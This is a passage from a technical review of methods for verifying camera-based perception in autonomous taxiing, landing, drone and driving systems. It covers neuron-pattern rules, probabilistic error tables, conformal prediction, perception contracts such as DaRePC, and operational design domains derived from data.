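| Centre line absent | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 100% | 69% |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft right of the line | 92% | 95% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft on the line | 14% | 46% |
| Heading towards the line | 74% | 17% |

The high scores for "centre line present" mean little without the share of images that have a centre line, because a rule that every image satisfied would also have a recall of 100%, and its precision would equal that share. The rule for "centre line absent" covers only 12% of the images without a line, so a monitor that used it to reject such images would miss most of them.

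One proposed use of these rules is to check requirements written in ordinary terms, such as "if the centre line is visible, the estimate is accurate". A program cannot check "the centre line is visible", so the engineer replaces it with the rule's condition on neurons. The tree is trained to find neuron conditions that guarantee the line is visible, which gives high precision. But a proof about those conditions covers every image with a visible line only if every such image satisfies them, which requires perfect recall.

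Using several rules for the same feature raises recall but can lower precision. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example with 4,000 images that have a feature. One rule correctly identifies 2,900 of them and makes 31 mistakes, and another identifies the remaining 1,100 and makes 221 mistakes. Accepting images that satisfy either rule raises recall from 72.5% to 100% but lowers precision from 98.9% to 94.1%.

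Formica and colleagues could not repeat the TaxiNet experiment because the network belongs to Boeing. They applied the method to handwritten digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision was above 99% in both cases, and average recall was 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma. But their features were the classes the networks had learned to recognise, or groups of those classes. Finding neurons for the digit 5 in a digit network is less surprising than finding neurons for shadows in a network trained to estimate distances.

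### Replacing the camera and network with a table

The statistical approach ignores the neurons. In their closed-loop analysis of 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table that gives, for each true position, the probability of each estimate. They calculated the probabilities from the 11,108 test images. For the heading, the table is:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated ahead | Estimated right |
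|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Ahead | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A second table does the same for the distance, which is divided into five strips. PRISM can combine these tables with the model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of rounds. The size of the network makes no difference, because the tables depend only on its outputs. A calculation for 30 rounds takes less than a tenth of a second.

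This method is valid only if the test images represent what the camera will see in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that they are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. The tables also assign zero probability to anything absent from the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left strip led to an estimate on the right side, but an error that occurs 0.7% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never appearing in 398 independent images.

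### From an error rate to a failure probability

An error rate for single images does not directly give the probability that the aircraft fails, because the controller can correct the effects of some errors. Suppose an aircraft is either on the centre line or to the side of it, and the network gives a wrong estimate 10% of the time. A correct estimate keeps the aircraft on the line or brings it back, while a wrong one moves it from the line to the side, or from the side off the taxiway.

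At each step, the probability of being on the line is 0.9 times the sum of the previous probabilities of being on the line and to the side. The probability of being to the side is 0.1 times the previous probability of being on the line. The probability of having left the taxiway grows by 0.1 times the previous probability of being to the side.

| Step | On the line | To the side | Off the taxiway |
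|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.762 | 0.077 | 0.161 |

In this model, the aircraft has a 16% chance of failing within 20 steps. It fails only after two wrong estimates in a row, so the chance depends heavily on whether errors cluster. If one wrong estimate were enough, the chance would be 88%.

For example, suppose the network is wrong 2% of the time in bright light and 18% of the time in the dark. If each step is independently light or dark with equal probability, the average error rate is again 10%, and the chance of failure in 40 steps is 30%. If the aircraft instead taxis for 20 steps in the light and then 20 in the dark, the chance of failure is 43%. A single table for all images gives 30% in both cases.

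### One table for each lighting condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* avoids this problem by using separate tables for bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimates the heading band correctly on 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. A scenario is a fixed number of steps, here 20, under one condition. For each scenario and starting position, PRISM calculates the probability of failure and the probability of each possible final position. The result of one scenario becomes the starting point of the next.

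The following results assume at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing ahead. They give the highest probability of failure consistent with this assumption.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

A developer who saw only the last row would not know that the system works fairly well in bright light and very badly in the dark. The exact percentages are less reliable, since they come from the same coarse model of the aircraft.

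The method can also work backwards to infer a precondition. In the two-state example, the chance of failure within 20 steps is 16.1% if the aircraft starts on the line and 23.8% if it starts to the side. To keep the overall chance at or below 20%, the aircraft must start on the line with a probability of at least about 50%. This is a weakest precondition in the sense used throughout, except that it restricts the probabilities of the starting positions instead of a single input.

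Such a condition is especially useful if it still holds at the end of the scenario. An aircraft that survives the 20 steps is on the line with a probability of 91%, so the condition holds again and the next scenario also has at most a 20% chance of failure. Over k scenarios, the chance of failure is at most 1 - (1 - 0.2)^k. For two scenarios this gives 36%, while the true value for an aircraft that starts on the line is 30%. The bound is loose, but it holds for any number of scenarios. (The paper's own two-state example claims a limit of 15%, but its numbers allow a failure probability of 17%.)

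With several kinds of lighting, the same starting condition has to be preserved under each, and the bound then holds for any order. For TaxiNet in bright light, one starting condition limits the failure probability to 1% per scenario, or 9.6% over ten. For an arbitrary mix of bright and dark, the limit is 30.6% per scenario, or 84% over five. The result supports restricting TaxiNet to bright light, but an expert still has to decide which conditions need their own tables. Two tables are not enough if rain or glare also affects the network.

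### Confidence bounds and new surroundings

Even a table for the right conditions contains only estimates of the error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but could not go beyond four rounds within two hours. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) put the intervals into the table itself. For each true state, they calculate a range for the probability of each estimate, and the model checker assumes the worst combination within these ranges. The guarantee therefore includes both a confidence level and a minimum success rate, such as "with 95% confidence in the table, the system succeeds at least 69% of the time".

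To check whether the table still applies in a new environment, they then collect data there, work out which error rates are plausible given those data, and calculate the probability that the rates lie within the old ranges. If this probability is high, the old guarantee probably still holds.

Peper and colleagues tested this in two case studies, neither of which used TaxiNet. In one, a simulated agent has to reach a target whose position it estimates with random noise. In the original environment, the new data gave probabilities between 65% and 78% that the old ranges still applied. When they added a constant error of 2.45 units or more to the estimates, the probability fell to zero. But an error of 2.45 already cut the agent's success rate from 100% to 51%. They left out smaller shifts, where it was unclear whether the old model still applied, so the experiment does not show whether the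 method detects problems early.

The reported probabilities are also medians over all the states. The theorem that carries the guarantee over requires the ranges to hold for the whole system, but the median can be good even if the ranges are badly wrong in nearly half of the states. Those could be the states where the aircraft is at the edge of the taxiway.

### Sets of possible positions

A network can also output several possible positions when its prediction is uncertain. Conformal prediction makes an ordinary classifier output a set of answers. Engineers run the classifier on labelled images not used in training, and choose a threshold so that the set includes the true answer in, for example, 95% of cases. The same rate holds on average for new images from the same distribution.

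*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. If the set contains positions that require opposite turns, the shield allows no action, and the system must stop or hand over control.

The method was tested on a small simulated robot that follows a taxiway line, with a network trained on images from the simulator. With conformal prediction sets at 95% coverage, the robot was less likely to fail than with a shield that used a single estimate, and it rarely got stuck. Raising coverage to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer still, but the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than without conformal prediction.

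Scarbro and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability only for a system that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 - (1 - λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their experiments, the bound for 30 steps is 96%, so it guarantees very little.

They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the robot goes, so the images it sees in operation come from a different distribution than those used to set the threshold. Another is that the 95% is an average, so the sets could contain the true position in 99% of bright images and only 60% of dark ones and still reach 95% overall, if about a tenth of the images were dark.

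### Guarantees for each situation in a safety case

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to keep such averages out of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It divides the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is intended to work, into situations such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk". Each situation gets its own guarantee, with an explicit measure of how uncertain that guarantee is.

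With r successes and s failures in a situation, the belief that the component works is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the remaining 2/(r + s + 2) is uncertainty. Without other information, half of the uncertainty counts towards the expected success rate. A situation with no data therefore has an uncertainty of 1 and an expected success rate of 50%.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a network that detects people in driving scenes:

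| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate doesn't show how poor performance is in fog. With only 22 cases, the estimate for fog is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even this range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats each person as an independent trial, and several of them may have appeared in the same picture. An engineer could exclude fog from the permitted conditions or collect more foggy images.

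During operation, the system may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to rain, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for rain. Misidentifying the situation distorts the estimated rates most where data are scarce, because even a few successes from clear weather, wrongly counted as fog, can make the rate in fog look much better.

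The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping the combinations. They also intend a perception component's guarantee to serve as evidence for the assumption of the component that uses its output, which is the discharge step of the assume-guarantee rule. So far they have applied the method only to single components.

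### Where neurons and positions meet

The controller's assumption concerns true and estimated positions, while the patterns in TaxiNet concern neurons. In their closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues partly linked the two by using a run-time guard based on rules that describe neuron values associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system rejects it and takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 82% passed.

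The published tables let us calculate how much the guard helps in the earlier example, where an aircraft in the far right strip, pointing right, must turn left at once. Without the guard, TaxiNet's estimate leads to a left turn about 80% of the time, assuming, as in the model, that errors in distance and heading are independent. Among images that pass the guard, the figure is about 88%, so the chance of immediate failure falls from about 20% to about 12%.

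The model also assumes that each new image has the same 18% chance of rejection, regardless of the previous one. Aborts would then be extremely rare, because the model allows ten failed readings before the system aborts. But Kadron and colleagues found that a pattern for wrong heading estimates could persist for 65 consecutive images. If a shadow or a worn line causes a rejection, the next image will probably show it too. The guard would then abort much more often than the model predicts, and the errors it misses would also cluster, which was more dangerous in the two-state example.

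The guard's rules depend on the size of an error, not on the command that follows, so the guard could be better matched to the controller. Engineers know the true position for every test image, so they could use the assumption to label each estimate as harmless or harmful, and learn neuron rules for those labels instead. They would still have to measure on new images, in each lighting condition, how often a harmful estimate passes the guard.

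## Environmental conditions for vision-based landing

The researchers who made separate error tables for bright and dark taxiway images chose those two conditions in advance. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for suitable conditions. Given a range of light levels and sun angles, it looks for a part of that range in which a camera-guided aircraft stays within its safety limits as it approaches the runway. The resulting precondition describes the surroundings rather than neurons or pixels, so a pilot can understand it.

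### What a perception contract requires

A perception contract assigns to each true state of the aircraft a set of allowed estimates. For a chosen set of starting states and environments, it has to meet two requirements:

- **Conformance:** in every environment in the set, and at every state the aircraft can reach, the perception system's estimate is one that the contract allows.
- **Correctness:** the aircraft stays within its safety limits even if the controller receives the least favourable estimates that the contract allows.

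If both requirements hold, the complete system is safe by the assume-guarantee rule. Either one is easy to meet alone. A contract that allows all estimates is always conformant, and one that allows only perfect estimates is correct for any reasonable controller.

Suppose an aircraft starts up to 4 metres to one side of the runway's centre line and must be within 3 metres of the line after one step and within 2 metres after two. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset. If the estimate is wrong by at most r metres, an offset of x metres becomes at most x/2 + r/2 metres.

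In ordinary light, the estimates are wrong by at most 1 metre. A contract with r = 1 is conformant, and it is also correct, since the offset is at most 2.5 metres after one step and 1.75 metres after two. In glare, the errors reach 3 metres. A contract that covers both conditions needs r = 3, but it is not correct because it allows an offset of 3.5 metres after the first step. If the designers exclude glare, r = 1 is enough.

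Establishing conformance requires only a rough outer bound on the states the aircraft will reach. The proof can then use the contract to derive a much tighter bound, so it does not have to assume what it is supposed to establish.

Unlike the weakest assumption for the taxiing controller, which did not depend on how TaxiNet behaved, a perception contract is built around the estimates that a particular system produces. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois first used the idea for lane keeping. In their paper on that work, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expected fully formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future.

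Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, learned lane-keeping contracts as decision trees from 24,144 pairs of true and estimated positions. A solver searched each proposed tree for an allowed estimate that would break the safety condition, and the learner used any such counterexample to correct the tree. In regions where all the training images had been safe, the contracts correctly classified about 99.9% of estimates from new simulated drives as safe or unsafe. They limited the lighting to day and dawn from the start, whereas the landing study includes the set of environments in its search.

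### Learning a contract from samples

Li and colleagues represent the allowed estimates at each state as a ball with a centre and a radius. The LearnContract procedure fits both to data:

1. Choose a target conformance, a margin ε and an acceptable probability of error δ. Calculate the number of samples, n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).
2. Draw n combinations of a state and an environment, and run the perception system on each.
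3. Fit a function that predicts the estimate from the true state. Its value is the centre of the ball.
4. Fit a second function for the radius, so that the share of sampled estimates inside the balls equals the target plus ε.

The ball need not be centred on the true state, so it can stay small even if the system always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the left.

For the landing system, the target was for at least 90% of estimates to lie inside the balls, with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. The formula gives about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. They conclude that if at least 91% of the sampled estimates lie inside the balls, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 90%.

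LearnContract fits the balls to the same samples that it counts to get this figure, so the figure has the same weakness as some of RF-ProVe's. The error is probably small because there are so many samples and the functions are simple.

### Shrinking the environment until the proof succeeds

The full algorithm, DaRePC, starts with all the environments under consideration and one "nominal" environment in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state. It keeps a list of starting regions left to check.

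1. Learn a contract for the current set of environments.
2. Take a starting region from the list and compute an outer bound on where the aircraft could be at each moment, given any estimates that the contract allows.
3. If this bound always lies inside the safety limits, the region is finished.
4. If at some moment the bound lies entirely outside the limits, stop and report the region and the current environments as a violation.
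5. If the bound lies partly outside, cut the starting region in two and return both halves to the list. Remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, learn a new contract and continue from step 2.

When the list is empty, the algorithm returns the last contract and the environments that remain.

In the example above, the glare would disappear in step 5. Step 4 would apply if the aircraft started between 6 and 10 metres from the line. Even with r = 1, its offset after one step would be between 2.5 and 5.5 metres, partly outside the limit of 3. After the cut, the half from 8 to 10 metres leads to offsets between 3.5 and 5.5 metres. No estimate that the contract allows can keep an aircraft starting there within the limit, so the algorithm reports a violation.

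Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always finishes if two conditions hold. First, the system must satisfy or violate its limits by some margin. Second, as the set of environments shrinks towards the nominal one, the contract must shrink towards the single estimate that the system gives there. They tested the second condition with 80,000 samples. After three and six rounds of shrinking, each contract lay inside the previous one, as the proof requires.

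This nesting also matters because DaRePC does not recheck a finished region when it learns a new contract. The earlier result remains valid only if the new contract allows nothing that the old one excluded. In the landing study, Li and colleagues used the final contract to compute the bound for the whole starting region, and the bound lay inside the limits.

Even if the procedure finishes, the remaining set of environments could be too small to be useful. Step 5 also removes environments based on the size of the errors, although a large error can be harmless, as it often was for the taxiing controller. The remaining set is therefore a sufficient condition, but usually not the weakest one.

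### Results for a landing aircraft and a racing drone

The first test system, AutoLand, guides an aircraft down a 3-degree slope from a distance of 2.3 kilometres and a height of 120 metres. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position and angles. The safety limits are a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and an aircraft that leaves them must abort the landing. The second system, DroneRace, flies a small drone through a series of gates. Both systems run real perception code on simulated images.

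| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | ambient light, fog |
| Samples required | about 34,500 | 5,756 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights within the limits, in conditions found safe | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
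| Flights that broke the limits, in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For AutoLand, the ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the sun's angle to the runway ranged from -0.1 to 0.6 radians. After 12 rounds, DaRePC had removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed conditions with ambient light near its nominal value of 1 and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points. At the same sun angles, ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6 was acceptable because the sunlight compensated for the low ambient light.

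The safe region depends on ambient light and sun angle together, so separate limits on each could not describe it. A rule such as "no landing with the sun between 14 and 23 degrees" would exclude dim conditions that are safe, and a rule on ambient light alone would allow landing in glare. Readers can see the safe region on a chart when there are only two conditions, but with five or six it would be as hard to review as the long lists of polytopes for the control tasks.

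The result applies to a small starting region, 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. When Li and colleagues enlarged it to 30 metres long and 40 metres high, DaRePC found a violation. It reported the starting states and environments involved, and all 30 flights simulated from them broke the limits. A precondition for landing therefore must include both the light and the aircraft's position at the start of the approach.

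For DroneRace, 23 rounds left a roughly round region near clear air and full light. The starting region was only 0.02 units wide in each direction. The drone's perception also fits the definition of a contract less well, because it combines the current image with earlier ones. Its estimate can differ between two flights that pass through the same point in the same fog. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, so the contract may not hold if the drone strays from it.

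### The gap between the proof and the images

The safety proof's main assumption is that every estimate lies inside the contract. This assumption fails in practice, even in the conditions found safe. In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside, an average of nearly 14 per landing. If such misses occurred independently, the chance of a landing without any would be about one in a million.

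All 30 landings nevertheless stayed within the limits, probably because the controller recovers from an occasional bad estimate. The proof does not add to the evidence from these flights. With no failures in 30 independent flights, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

A contract could support a stronger claim if misses were much rarer. A landing involves about 1,000 estimates, so a miss rate of one in 100,000 would keep the chance of any miss during a landing below 1%. Establishing that rate with 99.9% confidence would take about 690,000 fresh samples with no misses. The balls would also have to be larger to include the worst estimates, and it might then no longer be possible to prove that the aircraft stays within its limits. The remaining set of safe environments would shrink or disappear.

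Better bounds on the errors could ease this conflict. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the possible states into groups and calculates a separate high-confidence error bound for each. A genetic algorithm chooses the groups to make the bounds as tight as possible. This made the safety analysis less pessimistic in two case studies, but the bounds remain statistical. Astorga and colleagues note that a proof cannot replace the sampling because, as with TaxiNet, nobody can formally describe the images that belong to each true state.

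### Working back from an estimate to the true state

The contract specifies which estimates are allowed for each true state, but during operation, as in taxiing, the system has only the estimate. An inverted contract gives the true states that could have produced that estimate. If a contract allows errors of up to 1 metre and the estimate is 3 metres, the true offset is between 2 and 4 metres.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to produce sets of possible positions for a pad on which a real quadcopter had to land. On test data, the pad's true position lay outside the set less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used the sets, while a controller that relied on a single position estimate failed.

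Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use an inverted contract to correct a car's perception while it drives. The car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. At each moment, the method does the following:

1. It computes a set of possible true states from the estimate, using a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates.
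2. It discards the states from which even perfect perception could not guarantee safety.
3. It picks the riskiest of the remaining states, such as the one with the shortest distance to the vehicle in front.
4. It gives the controller the values that a perfect sensor would report in that state.

Simulated tests of the correction covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the ordinary networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and kept the original nine safe. On average, the corrected drives took 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by simply stopping.

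The result depended strongly on the controller. According to the published table, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to times when the true state lay outside the computed set. This happened 8.8% of the time on separate test data. At that rate, it probably also happened in many of the drives that ended safely, so it may not fully explain the failures.

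The safety theorem assumes that the sets always contain the true state, and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is plausible for braking, because braking that is hard enough at 10 metres is also hard enough at 20. It is much less plausible for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, but the same command could push a car on the right side out of the lane, even if that car is slightly closer to the centre and so less at risk. If the set includes positions on both sides, no single "riskiest" state represents them all.

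### Conditions that nobody listed

To use DaRePC's result as a precondition, an airport or aircraft must be able to measure or calculate the conditions in it. The sun's angle is easy to calculate from the date, the time and the direction of the runway. But an ambient light of 0.6 is a simulator setting, and someone would have to match it to a light meter reading. The drone's fog scale, which runs from 0 to 1, would also have to be matched to a physical measurement.

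The list of conditions must also include everything that noticeably affects the estimates, because the definition of a contract assumes that the aircraft's state and the listed conditions fully determine the estimate. This is true in a simulator where only light and sun angle change. On a real runway, puddles, tyre marks or dirt on the lens could change the estimate while light and sun angle stay the same.

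Suppose that, in the centre-line example, the errors are at most 1 metre on a dry runway but 3 metres on a wet one, and all the samples come from a dry runway. The contract with r = 1 then passes every test, however many dry-runway samples are added. On a wet day in ordinary light, a monitor that checks only the light would report that the precondition holds, but the aircraft could be 3.5 metres from the line after one step.

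Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on experts to name the most important factors. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mitra calls the uncertainties that a contract quantifies "known unknowns". Engineers could look for missing factors by collecting real images on different days under the same listed conditions. If the estimates vary much more than the contract allows, the list is incomplete.

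The group moved closer to real images in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which uses Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with adjustable light and snow. The algorithm again removes environments until a proof succeeds, but it now has to prove that the aircraft's deviation from its planned path keeps shrinking until it is below a set limit. It found suitable conditions for both these images and simulated ones. Unlike the main 2023 analysis, the analysis of the Google Earth images includes snow but leaves out the sun's angle.

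A change in an unlisted factor is one kind of distribution shift, where the images in use differ statistically from those in the samples. Li and colleagues listed such shifts as a limitation in 2023. In 2025, Peper and colleagues still found no study of perception contracts under visual conditions other than those used to build them.

### How often researchers state their assumptions

Mitra's group at least names the conditions on which its results depend. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* examines how common this is in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety. It identifies 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gives each assumption one or more labels. Only 8.5% of the labels concern sensing or perception and 7.1% concern the environment and other agents in it, while more than half concern the mathematical model.

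According to the survey, a guarantee about a model applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold where the system operates. The survey recommends that researchers state limits on sensor noise and minimum detection rates, and show how their results change when those limits are loosened. It also finds that many safety guarantees hold only for particular starting states, and recommends reporting the size of that set. In the landing study, for example, safety was proved for one starting region but violated when that region was enlarged.

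These figures count the assumptions researchers wrote down, and the survey did not measure how often anyone checked them on a working system. The figures may also understate the attention given to perception. Labelling required judgement, the survey may have counted some assumptions about sensors under a broad modelling label, and researchers may have omitted others because of page limits. The choice of papers probably also favoured modelling over perception.

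### Operating conditions derived from recorded data

Experts usually write a system's operational design domain early in a project. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, at the German Aerospace Center, instead derive it from conditions that have already been recorded:

1. Each recorded condition receives a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The function is wider where other records are close.
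2. For a new condition, the method combines the values of all the functions into a score, 1 - (1 - a1)(1 - a2)..., where a1, a2 and so on are the separate values. Two values of 0.5 give a score of 0.75.
3. If experts have marked some conditions as outside the domain, the method narrows the functions that contribute most there until the score is low enough.
4. It sets a threshold using records held back from the first step, so that no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%, should fall below it. Conditions that reach the threshold belong to the domain.

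The method was tested on data for two collision-avoidance systems, one vertical and one horizontal, whose intended domains were already known. With the 10% setting, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known domain. The method covered only 59% of the vertical domain and 46% of the horizontal one because the records did not cover large parts of either.

The method can follow irregular shapes. In one test, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data. The smallest convex shape around the remaining records included 55% of the test points from that region, while their method included 4%. When they marked the removed records as outside the domain, their method's share fell to 0.6%.

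Coverage here means the share of the intended domain, which may differ from the share of conditions in which the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues say that their domain reflects where the data are dense and does not establish which conditions are safe. If an airline had recorded hundreds of landings in glare, and pilots had broken off many of them, their method would include glare unless someone marked those records as outside the domain, whereas DaRePC would remove it. If nobody had recorded a landing in dim light with the sun at 20 degrees, the data-based domain would leave out a condition that DaRePC found safe in simulation.

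Engineers could use the two results together if both describe the same measurable conditions. DaRePC's region would show where landings should be safe if the contract holds, and the data-based domain would show where there are enough real flights to test the contract. Engineers could initially restrict the system to conditions in both, then add others after collecting real images under those conditions and measuring the conformance again. Neither method would detect a wet runway if nobody had recorded whether it was wet.
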